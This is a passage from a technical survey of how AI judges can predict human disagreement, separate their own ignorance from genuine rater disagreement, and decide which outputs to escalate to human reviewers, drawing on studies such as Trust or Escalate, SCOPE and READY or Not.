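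The results support the method more strongly than they support the theory behind the four states. Human disagreement was higher under convergent agreement, which the theory treats as safe, than under divergent agreement. This finding needs confirmation because only 41 posts were in the safe state, but a developer should not rely on the theory alone to justify automating decisions on such posts. The moderators also split 3–2 on 762 of the 1,000 posts. The prompts may have caused many of these splits, since a moderator told to prevent harm and one told to protect free expression will often disagree about an offensive post, whatever ordinary people think of it.

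The comparison also didn't test asking the moderator to estimate what share of annotators would agree, the question that worked best for Ni and colleagues. Stated confidence performed worst, but that was the moderator's confidence in its own decision. A single prompt asking for the share would take about a fifth as much compute as five moderators, so developers should try it first.

### How noisy votes affect the test

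A good predictor can have a low AUROC when few people rate each output, because the votes used to test it are noisy. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 200 split the pool 70–30 and 800 split it 95–5. If three people rate each output and any dissent counts as disagreement, even a predictor that predicted the true split for every output would have an AUROC of only 0.71, because chance decides many of the labels. With ten raters per output and a threshold of three dissenters, the same predictor would score 0.92.

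This makes it hard to compare AUROCs from datasets with different numbers of raters. An AUROC of 0.65 could be close to the best possible result on one dataset and far from it on another. Within one dataset, all the predictors are scored against the same noisy votes, so their ranking is more informative than their scores.

Three votes on each of many outputs may be enough to train a predictor, but testing it takes more votes per output. A developer could have ten people rate each of 200 outputs from the task at hand, then check whether the predictor ranks the contested ones higher. If about 50 of the 200 are contested, an AUROC of 0.72 would have a standard error of about 0.045. That is precise enough to show that the predictor is better than guessing, but not to distinguish between predictors with true AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.66 unless their errors are strongly correlated.

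## How to separate an evaluator's ignorance from real disagreement

A judge may predict that people will split 50–50 on an output because it has good reason to expect disagreement, or because it has no information about how people would vote and so gives both answers the same probability. If people really are divided, asking ten of them would only confirm the prediction. If the judge was ignorant, all ten might agree, and the developer would learn that the prediction was wrong.

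Aleatoric uncertainty about the next rater's answer comes from real disagreement among raters, so more labels cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is the evaluator's ignorance of how those raters would judge, which more labels reduce.

### How uncertainty about the next label divides

Let $p$ be the true split in the pool, which nobody observes directly. An evaluator can hold a belief about $p$ that covers many possible splits, some more likely than others. If $m$ is the average of these splits and $y$ is the next rater's label, then

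$$H(m) = E[H(p)] + I(y;p).$$

The left side is the entropy of the average prediction, or total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the possible splits, which is the aleatoric part. The second is the mutual information between the next label and the split, which is the epistemic part. It measures how much we should expect to learn about the pool from one more label.

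Suppose an evaluator is certain that the pool splits 50–50 on an output. Its total uncertainty is 0.69, all of it aleatoric, so another label would not reduce it. Now suppose the evaluator is certain that the pool is unanimous but considers either answer equally likely. The total is again 0.69, but all of it is epistemic, and a single label would eliminate it. A developer who ranks outputs by total uncertainty would rank these two equally and waste half the labels on the first.

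### A prediction worth a few labels

Lail proposes a way to estimate the two parts for a judge whose inner workings the developer cannot see.

1. The judge predicts what share of raters would choose each answer.
2. A regression estimates how many human labels this prediction is worth, a number called the trust. It uses the judge's stated confidence, how much the prediction changes when the prompt is reworded, how many labels the output already has, and how closely the output resembles others that people have labelled.
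3. The prediction and the trust define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe a belief about shares. With a trust of five, a 50–50 prediction counts as 2.5 imaginary votes for each answer.
4. The model adds any real labels to the imaginary votes.

The regression uses existing labels to learn how much to trust the judge's predictions, without retraining the judge. Trust should be high if people's votes scatter around the predictions no more than random sampling would cause, and low if the votes are often far from the predictions.

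With two possible answers, a trust of $\lambda$ and $n$ real labels, the variance of the estimated share is

$$\frac{m(1-m)}{\lambda+n+1}.$$

The table shows the model applied to three outputs, each with a prediction that counts as much as five labels. Output B already has ten labels, split five to five.

| | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's prediction | 50–50 | 50–50 | 80–20 |
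| Labels in hand | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total uncertainty (entropy) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Epistemic part | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Variance of the estimated share | 0.042 | 0.016 | 0.027 |
| Expected fall in variance from one more label | 0.0069 | 0.0010 | 0.0044 |

A and B have the same entropy, but another label on A would reduce the variance seven times as much as another label on B, because B's ten labels have already shown that the pool is divided. Entropy also ranks B above C, although another label on C would reduce the variance over four times as much as one on B. This happens because entropy depends only on how even the predicted split is, not on how much evidence supports it.

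Lail tested ranking outputs by entropy in a simulation where the model's assumptions held exactly. When outputs differed only in how many labels they already had, this ranking reduced error by about a third less than the best choice of outputs would have. When all outputs had equal trust and equal numbers of labels, it reduced error as much as the best choice.

### A test with dice

People's true split on an output is never known exactly, so Lail first tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice with known biases. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would fall. Some descriptions contained no information about the bias, and others revealed almost all of it. Up to ten actual rolls per die then served as labels. Lail used the entropy of a die's true odds to represent real disagreement, and measured error as the distance between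 the estimated and true odds.

The aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of 0.45 with true disagreement and −0.12 with error. The epistemic estimate's correlations with the same two quantities were 0.08 and 0.66. Each estimate therefore tracked its intended quantity and little else. As rolls accumulated, the average epistemic estimate fell from 0.19 to 0.05, while the aleatoric estimate hardly changed.

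The judge's stated confidence was useless by comparison. It averaged 91 out of 100 for dice with uninformative descriptions, where the predictions were poor, and 15 for dice with the most informative descriptions, where they were nearly perfect. The judge may have been reporting confidence in something else, such as the outcome of a roll. Even so, a developer who escalated low-confidence cases would have done no better than chance.

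The regression was given the level of detail of each description, on a four-level scale. Developers usually lack this information, which is close to knowing in advance where the judge is ignorant. The dice results also gave no clear evidence that the epistemic estimate leads to better choices about where to collect labels. When this judge had no information, it predicted equal odds, so its most ignorant predictions also had the highest entropy, and ranking by the epistemic estimate mostly matched ranking by entropy.

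### The near-tie on ChaosNLI

In the second test, the same judge predicted how annotators had voted on 3,113 ChaosNLI items. Its predictions were off by an average Manhattan distance of 0.46, about three times the noise ceiling. Lail gave the model between zero and ten labels per item, used each rule to choose 10% of the items for more labels, and measured the improvement in the estimates by comparing them with 50 labels withheld from the model.

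| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels first | 14.3 |
| Largest expected gain from one more label | 12.7 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |
| Highest entropy after adding the labels in hand | 6.9 |

Each figure is the total reduction in Manhattan distance over the 311 chosen items, so the best rule removed about 0.05 per item. It removed 83% more error than ranking by the judge's entropy, which did no better than random choice. But Lail's planned main comparison was between entropy and the largest expected gain, and its result was inconclusive, with an advantage of 4.5 and a 95% interval from −2.2 to 9.4. The epistemic ranking's advantage of 6.8 has an interval from 1.7 to 11.9, but it is one of several unplanned comparisons. There was no clear difference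 at budgets below 10%.

The epistemic ranking beat "fewest labels first", which needs no model, by only 0.7, with an interval from −6.3 to 7.1. The difference was small because the regression gave nearly every prediction the same weight, equivalent to about five labels, so the epistemic ranking depended mainly on how many labels each item already had.

The test therefore does not show that, on human judgments, the model can find the outputs a judge is ignorant about when all of them have the same number of labels. This is the more ambitious half of the method, and it applies to most outputs, since nobody has labelled them. Counting labels cannot rank outputs that have none, and with equal trust the epistemic ranking nearly matches the entropy ranking, which was worthless in this test. A proper test needs items that many people have rated and that vary in how familiar they are to the judge,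 and Lail knows of no public dataset that offers both.

### Uncertainty scores on ambiguous questions

Many developers have no labels to add and rely on a score computed from the model alone. Researchers have mostly tested such scores on models answering factual questions, but a judge's verdict is also an answer, so the same problems can arise.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) explains why these scores work on questions with one right answer and fail on others. It defines epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence between the true distribution of answers and the model's prediction. This is the model's actual error, whereas Lail's epistemic term is an estimate made without knowing the true distribution. If only one answer is right, high entropy guarantees a large error. For example, a model that gives two answers 50% each has a divergence of at least 0.69,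 because the right answer gets at most half the probability.

If both answers can be right, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, a 50–50 prediction has a divergence of zero when the truth is an even split and 0.69 when one answer is always right. Tomov and colleagues prove that any prediction is perfect under some possible truth and badly wrong under another. No formula that uses only the prediction can distinguish these cases.

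They tested this on two sets of questions with several valid answers, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" (heat, fuel or oxygen). They estimated the true distribution by counting how often each answer appears with the question's keywords in Wikipedia. The table shows how often a score correctly ranked two questions by the model's error, where 0.5 is guessing. Semantic entropy samples several answers from one model, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. The ensemble score is the mutual information from the earlier formula, estimated from how much three models disagree.

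| Score | One right answer (TriviaQA) | Several answers (MAQA) | Several answers (AmbigQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

On the most ambiguous questions, many scores showed lower uncertainty where the model's error was larger. Wikipedia counts are a debatable standard, because a model that always answers "oxygen" has a large error by this measure even though its answer is always correct. The proof does not depend on these counts, however, and it applies directly to a judge that predicts vote shares.

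Ambiguity can also make a score too low. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set had a single answer, one accepted any of several answers, and one was too vague to answer without clarification. They tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models, discarding the most uncertain answers first and measuring how much the quality of the rest improved. On this measure, 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is ideal.

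The scores reached 0.45 to 0.64 with single-answer questions, but only 0.26 to 0.43 with questions that had several valid answers, because the models spread their probability over the valid answers and so looked ignorant. When vague questions were mixed with the single-answer ones, the scores were 0.34 to 0.45, because the models were less uncertain on the vague questions than on questions they got wrong. They almost never responded with a clarifying question and instead answered consistently under one interpretation.

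That second failure matters more for finding contested outputs. If a request has two reasonable readings and a judge always adopts the same one, its verdicts will be stable and confident even when raters disagree. Current judges may notice vague requests more often than the models tested, because none of those was a reasoning model and the strongest, GPT-4.1, gave much better confidence reports on single-answer questions than the small models did.

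Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tried to correct the scores by training a separate classifier to predict whether a question is ambiguous, then using its output to adjust the predicted chance of error. For example, "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" can refer to all 256 levels or only the 21 before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor based on semantic entropy gave the model's acceptable answer a 74% chance of being wrong. The adjustment reduced this to almost zero.

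On the measure that Goloburda and colleagues used, the adjustment raised the result for semantic entropy from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA with Qwen3-14B. The result for a combination of all six scores in the study rose only from 0.56 to 0.57. Ambiguity was hard to predict, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA and about 0.62 on TriviaQA.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from knowing about ambiguity. On TriviaQA, the classifier's predictions raised semantic entropy's result from 0.64 to 0.76, but the ambiguity labels it was trained to predict raised it only to 0.67. For another score, the predictions raised the result from 0.20 to 0.57 and the labels did not help. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label, but the difference is so large that the classifier more likely picked up other signs of error.

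### The case against separating them

Critics of the aleatoric–epistemic split argue that the two estimates rarely measure different things in practice. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement (2024)* found rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 between them on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, for every method it tested that uses the entropy formula. At 0.99, the two estimates rank the images almost identically. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement (2024)* found that neither of the two standard methods it tested separated the two kinds of uncertainty, and warned against using such estimates in high-stakes settings without testing them there first.

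Part of the problem comes from how the two kinds of uncertainty are calculated. The usual method runs several models, takes the average of their entropies as the aleatoric part, and treats the rest of the total as epistemic. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that with few models, some combinations of the two values are impossible. Suppose four of five models are certain of answer A and the fifth gives it 90%. The only uncertainty comes from one model's doubt, yet the formula classifies two thirds of it as aleatoric (0.065 of 0.098). Larger image models make more confident predictions, so this distortion affects more cases, and for the largest models in the study the epistemic share fell to about 20%. Adding models to the ensemble reduces the distortion. Lail's model avoids it by computing both parts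 from a formula rather than from a handful of predictions.

Some methods estimate a question's ambiguity by having a language model answer several clarified versions of it, which are also generated, and measuring how much the answers differ. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Answers to Interpretations* that the model's ignorance can distort this estimate. "When did the series The Office end?" could refer to the British or the American series, but a model that has learned only one of the dates may give it for both, which hides the ambiguity. A model can also give different answers to differently worded versions of a clear question, which makes the question look ambiguous.

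Nahum and colleagues instead measured how many distinct interpretations of an input a model could generate, without having it answer any of them. This significantly weakened the estimate's correlation with epistemic uncertainty in 62% of the settings they tested, but the average AUROC for detecting ambiguous inputs rose only from 0.61 to 0.63.

Some researchers also doubt that two categories are enough. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci argue in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* that popular definitions contradict each other. Missing information, which the HealthBench data linked to physicians' disagreement, can lead to such a contradiction. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) classify the uncertainty in a question such as "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" as aleatoric, which they call irreducible, but then reduce it by asking the user for details.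 A developer therefore has to say what kind of evidence could reduce the uncertainty before categorizing it.

### Why a second label helps

Ignorance and real disagreement may occur in the same places, so a strong correlation between a method's estimates of the two does not prove that the method has failed. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built 13 datasets in which they could calculate both quantities exactly. The true values had an average correlation of 0.42. When they defined epistemic uncertainty (ignorance) as the spread of the explanations that still fit the data, the correlation between the estimates was at most 0.15 higher than the true correlation for most methods. The excess was larger when the definition also included the model's bias. These datasets involve predicting numbers from tables,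 so the results may not carry over to judges.

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the entropy-based quantities usually used to separate these two kinds of uncertainty can be poor estimates of what people take them to measure, but can still help in choosing which data to collect. Lail uses mutual information for this purpose.

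The most direct way to separate an evaluator's ignorance from real disagreement is to collect more than one independent opinion per case. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) describes a model that predicts a 50% chance that a patient needs a cast for each X-ray in a large group. Either every scan is a toss-up, or half clearly need a cast and half clearly don't, but the model can't tell which are which. With one doctor's opinion per scan, both cases produce about half "yes" and half "no". If two doctors judge each scan independently, they will disagree on about half the toss-ups but never on the clear scans.

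This is compatible with the proof by Tomov and colleagues that ignorance and disagreement cannot be told apart using a prediction alone. The second opinion supplies the missing information, and Lail's regression needs it too. With one label per output, the model's probability for that label equals the judge's predicted share at every level of trust, so the data cannot be used to estimate how much to trust the judge. A dataset such as PRISM, with one participant per conversation, therefore cannot support this kind of model.

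A developer can apply the idea without a complex model. Suppose a judge predicts a 50–50 split on 500 outputs, and two randomly chosen people rate each one. If all 500 outputs divide the pool evenly, the two ratings will differ on about 250. If they differ on only 150, or 30%, the average Gini impurity within an output is about 0.30, compared with the 0.50 that a 50–50 prediction implies. The 0.20 difference measures the judge's ignorance. People lean clearly one way on many of these outputs, but the judge's predictions don't show which way. Buying more labels for this group would be worthwhile. The standard error of the 30% is only about two percentage points.

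The result describes the group but does not identify which of its outputs people disagree about. Ahdritz and colleagues prove a guarantee with the same limit. If a model's predicted mixture of splits matches the real mixture in each group of inputs that receive the same prediction, its aleatoric estimate is correct on average over each group but can be wrong for any single input.

Training can also help separate an evaluator's ignorance from real disagreement. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models (2026)* trains the estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty on separate targets, using annotators' disagreement as the aleatoric target where the data include it, and reports a weaker correlation between the two estimates. This is encouraging but not sufficient, because Wizgall and colleagues found that the methods with the least excess correlation did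 not give the most accurate estimates.

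## How to choose which outputs people review

Lail's epistemic ranking is meant to help developers decide where to collect more labels by showing where a judge lacks information about human opinion. Review is meant to correct grades instead. Human disagreement may show that a grade is doubtful, but review only helps if the reviewer is more likely than the judge to be right.

### What one review is worth

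Suppose a reviewer's verdict replaces the judge's on a question with two possible answers. If both are right or both are wrong, nothing changes. The review removes an error when the reviewer is right and the judge is wrong, and adds one when the judge is right and the reviewer is wrong. The expected gain is therefore

$$G = s\,\big[P(\text{reviewer right, judge wrong}) - P(\text{judge right, reviewer wrong})\big],$$

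where $s$ is the stakes, meaning the cost of an error on that output. Adding the chance that both are right to each probability leaves the difference unchanged and gives a simpler form:

$$G = s\,(e_J - e_R),$$

where $e_J$ and $e_R$ are the error rates of the judge and the reviewer.

In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, using the human majority's verdicts on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident removed about 30 errors and took roughly 1,540 individual ratings, or about 51 per error removed. In the comparison of committees with Sonnet by Shi and colleagues, replacing all of Sonnet's answers with a committee's would have added errors on average.

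An invented example shows how much the choice of outputs matters. A developer has 1,000 graded outputs and can have people review only 100 of them. Most are clear, 100 are hard but have a right answer, and 100 are value-laden. People disagree about the value-laden outputs because they want different things, so "error" there means departing from the majority view.

| Outputs | Number | Judge's error rate | Reviewer's error rate | Errors removed by 100 reviews |
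|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 3% | 2% | 1 |
| Hard | 100 | 30% | 15% | 15 |
| Value-laden | 100 | 35% | 35% | 0 |

The judge makes 89 errors in total, with more on value-laden outputs than on any other kind. But reviewing value-laden outputs removes no errors, because a single reviewer disagrees with the majority as often as the judge does. People disagree about both hard and value-laden outputs, so a developer who selects by disagreement alone might review 50 of each. That would remove 7.5 errors, compared with 2.3 if the outputs were chosen at random, but only half as many as reviewing hard outputs alone would remove.

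Stakes can change the ranking. If an error on a clear output did more than 15 times as much harm as an error on a hard one, reviewing the clear outputs would prevent more harm.

Value-laden outputs need a different remedy. If the pool splits 65–35, the majority of a five-person panel disagrees with the pool's majority about 24% of the time, compared with 35% for one reviewer. But 100 reviews are enough for only 20 such panels, which would remove 2.3 errors, no more than random selection does. Panels are more useful when many outputs raise the same question, such as whether a model should refuse a certain kind of request. The developer could put that question to 25 people, whose majority would match the pool's about 94% of the time, and write the answer into the judge's rubric. That rule could correct most of the 35 errors and leave 75 reviews for the hard outputs. The developer could also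 set the policy without following the majority.

The same reasoning applies to the posts that Wawer and Chudziak's four-state signal marks for human review, if these do reflect conflicts of values.

Developers can estimate these error rates with a pilot study. They could take 100 outputs of each kind, have ordinary reviewers grade them, and compare both the reviewers' and the judge's grades with expert-verified answers. For the hard outputs, the estimated gain of 15 points would have a standard error of about five points, which is precise enough to justify the reviews. For the clear outputs, the standard error would be about two points, which is too large to distinguish a gain of one point from a loss.

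### How *Trust or Escalate* sets a threshold

Most methods for choosing what to review rely on the judge's confidence. They accept a verdict if the confidence is above a threshold and otherwise escalate it to a person or a stronger judge. The share of verdicts they accept is called the coverage. The simplest approach is to accept verdicts with at least 90% confidence and hope that 90% of them are right, but this fails if the judge is overconfident.

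Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose the threshold so that accepted verdicts agree with people at a rate the developer sets. When the judge compares two answers, their method has five steps.

1. The developer prompts the judge several times, typically five. Each prompt includes a few examples of one annotator's past choices and asks the judge to predict that annotator's verdict. The average of the resulting probabilities gives both the verdict and the confidence. Jung and colleagues call this "simulated annotators".
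2. People label a calibration set, which had 500 comparisons in the main experiments. If several people label a comparison, the majority counts.
3. The developer starts with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and gradually lowers it. At each level, the developer counts how many verdicts the judge would keep and how many of those conflict with the human label.
4. From these counts, the developer calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement. The lowest threshold reached before this limit exceeds the permitted rate becomes the final one.
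5. A stronger judge receives whatever the weaker one did not accept and has its own threshold, calibrated in the same way. Outputs that no judge in the sequence accepts remain without an automated verdict.

The upper limit in step 4 protects the developer against a lucky calibration set. If the judge keeps $n$ verdicts and $k$ of them conflict with people, the limit is the highest disagreement rate $R$ that satisfies

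$$P(\text{at most } k \text{ conflicts in } n \text{ verdicts} \mid R) \ge \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the chance of failure the developer will tolerate. Suppose the developer permits 10% disagreement and sets $\delta$ to 10%. With 12 conflicts in 200 verdicts, the observed rate is 6% and the upper limit is about 8.8%, so the threshold can go lower. With 27 conflicts in 300 verdicts, the observed rate is 9%, which looks acceptable, but the upper limit is about 11.5%, so this threshold is too low.

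The method guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that accepted verdicts agree with people at the chosen rate or better. The guarantee holds for weak judges as well as strong ones, because the method accepts fewer of a weak judge's verdicts. It requires the calibration set to resemble the outputs the judge will grade later.

Jung and colleagues set a target of 90% agreement and tested the method on pairs of summaries. They repeated the test 1,000 times with different random calibration sets.

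| Method | Coverage | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, accept if confidence is at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold set by the observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Full method with three judges | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Using the upper limit instead of the observed rate roughly doubled the share of runs that met the target and reduced coverage only slightly. With a target of 85%, the full method covered 63.2% of comparisons between chatbot answers. The two cheaper judges, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, made more than four fifths of the accepted verdicts. When the calibration answers came from different chatbots than the test answers, the method still met the target in about 91% of runs, although coverage fell to 55.4%.

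Simulating annotators may not be what improves the confidence scores. On one set of chatbot answers, the method reduced GPT-4's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. When Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' choices in the examples with coin flips, the error still fell to 0.113. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the annotators' preferences, perhaps from averaging over varied prompts. Using five prompts per judge instead of one increased the share of chatbot comparisons the method covered from 60.9% to 63.2%, but raised the cost from 0.66 to 2.85 times that of a single GPT-4 pass.

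### Why contested outputs go to people even when the judge is right

The guarantee covers agreement with people, not correctness. When people split 70–30 on an output, even a judge that gives the majority answer will disagree with a single person's label 30% of the time and with the majority vote of three people 22% of the time. A developer who permits 10% disagreement therefore can't accept many outputs like this one, however good the judge is.

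When Jung and colleagues had three to five people re-rate chatbot comparisons, the raters agreed more, as expected, on the comparisons the judges had accepted. An average of 90.2% of raters backed the majority answer on those, against 81.5% on the rest. Jung and colleagues see this as a strength of the method because it shows that the judges are uncertain about outputs that people also find subjective, and not because of superficial features such as length. The method also has a drawback for a developer with few reviewers, because it sends them the outputs on which one person's opinion is least likely to be enough.

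The guarantee is also an average. If people split 95–5 on 80% of accepted outputs and 70–30 on the other 20%, a judge that always picks the majority answer matches a single person's label 90% of the time overall. That satisfies a 90% guarantee, even though the judge matches only 70% of people on the more divisive outputs. In one published example, Mistral-7B's verdict on two summaries of a teenager's question about credit cards was accepted, although only 60% of annotators agreed on the better summary.

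Most of these tests left out ties, which makes agreement easier. On a dataset that included ties, GPT-4 matched the human label only 63.2% of the time. With a target of 80% agreement, the full method covered 42.6% of that dataset.

### A cheaper signal and a looser guarantee

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) replaces the simulated annotators with two prompts. The judge compares the two answers once in each order, and the developer averages the two probabilities it gives that a particular answer is better. Suppose the judge gives an answer a 95% chance of being better when it comes first and 15% when it comes second. The average is 55%, so the method treats the verdict as highly uncertain, although either prompt alone would have produced a confident verdict. This catches order bias even on outputs that people agree about.

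The two-prompt signal was better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. With Qwen2.5-14B as the judge, its AUROC was 0.78 on MT-Bench and 0.74 on Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.60 and 0.61 for simulated annotators. But it requires access to the judge's probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide.

SCOPE also sets its threshold differently. Let $\alpha$ be the permitted error rate, $n$ the number of accepted verdicts in the calibration set and $k$ the number of those that are wrong. The method chooses the loosest threshold for which

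$$k + 1 \le \alpha n.$$

With $\alpha$ at 10%, 27 errors require at least 280 accepted verdicts. A threshold that accepts 300 verdicts with 27 errors therefore passes, though it failed the stricter test in *Trust or Escalate*. SCOPE can accept more verdicts because its guarantee is weaker. Its error limit holds on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, while *Trust or Escalate* gives a high probability that the limit holds for the set the developer actually has. In SCOPE's tests with a 10% limit, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%, so many individual runs probably exceeded the limit. A developer who can collect only one calibration set may prefer the stricter test.

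Coverage depends heavily on the limit. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge on MT-Bench, SCOPE accepted 7% of verdicts at a 5% limit, 54% at 10% and 79% at 15%. Stronger current judges would probably raise coverage, but human disagreement caps it at a strict limit.

In the published results, Llama at the 10% limit had about 46% of its MT-Bench verdicts escalated, and about 61% of these matched the human label. On Chatbot Arena, the corresponding match rate was about 68%. Reviewers are useful only if they match the human label more often than the judge did. On an output that splits people 70–30, a second person matches the first only 58% of the time, so sending it to one more person could lower the measured agreement. Reviewers would help more on escalated outputs where the only problem was that the order of the answers affected the judge's verdict.

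### How much review a target requires

A guarantee for accepted verdicts leaves open how good the final grades will be, because that also depends on the reviewers. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measure the accuracy of the whole system:

$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,h,$$

where $c$ is the coverage, $a$ is the accuracy of accepted verdicts and $h$ is the reviewers' accuracy on escalated ones. If the AI's own accuracy on the escalated cases is $j$, review improves the system by $(1-c)(h-j)$. This is the share of cases reviewed multiplied by the average gain per review when all errors cost the same.

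The study tested 16 AI agents on 750 medical audits. The agents were not grading AI outputs, but the decision to accept or escalate a verdict has the same form in both tasks. In one type of case, an agent searched an intensive-care patient's record to decide whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Chatrath and colleagues chose a confidence threshold for each agent using half the cases and tested it on the other half.

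GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on the first half, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of the test cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Chatrath and colleagues attribute the difference to Sonnet's confidence scores, which separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5.4's did (AUROC 0.68 against 0.60). However, the results for each type of verdict imply that Sonnet was also more accurate on the test half, at about 75% against 69%, which may explain part of the difference.

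Confidence scores can also be too coarse to use. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different confidence levels on the first half of the cases. No threshold between them met the target with the required safety margin, so the only option was to review every case.

No clinicians reviewed the escalated cases. The study instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, and the results depend strongly on that number. Across all agents and 31 reliability targets, an average of 53.0% of cases needed review. That average rose to 76.3% when reviewers were assumed to be right 80% of the time.

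### Reviewing every indeterminate verdict

The agents could also answer that a case was indeterminate because data were missing or the medical question was ambiguous. Such verdicts can be correct, so Chatrath and colleagues expected that automatically escalating all of them would waste reviewers' time. They compared a rule that did this and applied a confidence threshold only to yes-or-no verdicts with a rule that applied a threshold to every verdict, regardless of type.

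The rule required people to review 48.9% of cases on average, compared with 53.0% for the confidence threshold alone, though it required more review than the threshold in 206 of the 496 combinations of agent and target. The rule did well because indeterminate verdicts were right only 49% of the time, while yes-or-no verdicts were right 76% of the time. Confidence still helped to separate right from wrong verdicts of each type, and Chatrath and colleagues expect that using verdict type and confidence together would work better than using either alone.

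This is encouraging for a developer who wants to escalate outputs that a judge calls unclear, but the benefit depends most on how accurate reviewers are assumed to be. If they are right 90% of the time on every case, reviewing an indeterminate verdict improves accuracy by 41 percentage points, and reviewing a yes-or-no verdict improves it by 14. If they are right only 60% of the time on indeterminate cases, the gain on those cases falls to 11 points, and it is better to review the yes-or-no verdicts. Such a drop is plausible because the HealthBench physicians disagreed about twice as often when a question lacked context, and a clinician who reads the same incomplete record as the agent has no more data than it had.

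### When predicted disagreement picks the wrong question

Reviewers do not always have to judge a whole output. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, consider a long document that an AI has scored on several aspects, where a person has time to judge only a few of them. Their rule ranks the aspects by how much a human judgment would improve the prediction of the final decision. In its simplest form, with one score per aspect and a linear prediction, the value of asking about an aspect is

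$$\beta^2 \times \operatorname{Var}(H_\perp).$$

$H_\perp$ is the part of the human score that the AI's scores can't predict, and $\beta$ is how strongly that part affects the final decision. A question is worth asking only if both are substantial.

The size of the gap between AI and human scores does not appear in the formula. Suppose an AI rates the clarity of every paper exactly 0.3 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer can correct this by subtracting 0.3, without asking anyone. Suppose the same AI gives every paper 0.6 for the rigour of its evidence, while people give half the papers 0.4 and half 0.8. The gap is only 0.2, but the AI's score contains no information about which papers are rigorous. A developer who asks people about the aspect with the largest expected gap would ask about clarity, where people's scores add nothing to the corrected AI scores.

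Tan and colleagues tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Two language models scored every paper on ten aspects, and a third, GPT-4.1, scored 1,995 of them. The task was to predict the average score from human reviewers. With GPT-5-mini, predictions from the AI scores alone were off by about 0.70 points on average, and those from all ten human aspect scores were off by 0.48. Predictions from the AI scores plus human scores for the three aspects the rule chose were also off by about 0.48.

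Choosing aspects by the predicted gap between AI and human scores was much less effective than the rule. With two aspects per paper, the error was 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than with the rule, which is similar to the loss from choosing at random. Ranking aspects only by their effect on the decision was often worse than choosing at random. The test concerns disagreement between an AI and people, not disagreement among people. The same reasoning applies when raters disagree, though, because their disagreement also doesn't show whether another judgment would change the decision.

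The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper: whether the evidence supported the claims, how original the work was and how significant it was. A fixed list therefore did just as well as examining each paper's AI scores. Before building a system to route individual outputs, a developer could check whether having people always judge the same one or two criteria is enough.

These results have a substantial limitation because no reviewer answered questions about selected aspects. A language model extracted the human aspect scores from existing reviews, which also contained the overall scores to be predicted. When Tan and colleagues used one reviewer's aspect scores to predict the average score of the others, two aspects still provided 86% to 94% of the improvement available from all ten.

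The rule never selected ethics for human review, because fewer than 4% of reviews discussed it and the human score hardly varied. A developer who followed the formula would let the AI judge the ethics of every paper. Tan and colleagues recommend that the organisation decide in advance which aspects people must always judge. In their test, always having people judge ethics added one question per paper and made almost no difference to the predictions. The equivalent for a judge of AI outputs would be to have people check every answer about drug doses, for example, even if raters seldom disagree about them. The developer sets the stakes in the gain formula and can't derive them from past disagreement.

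### Finding errors that have a right answer

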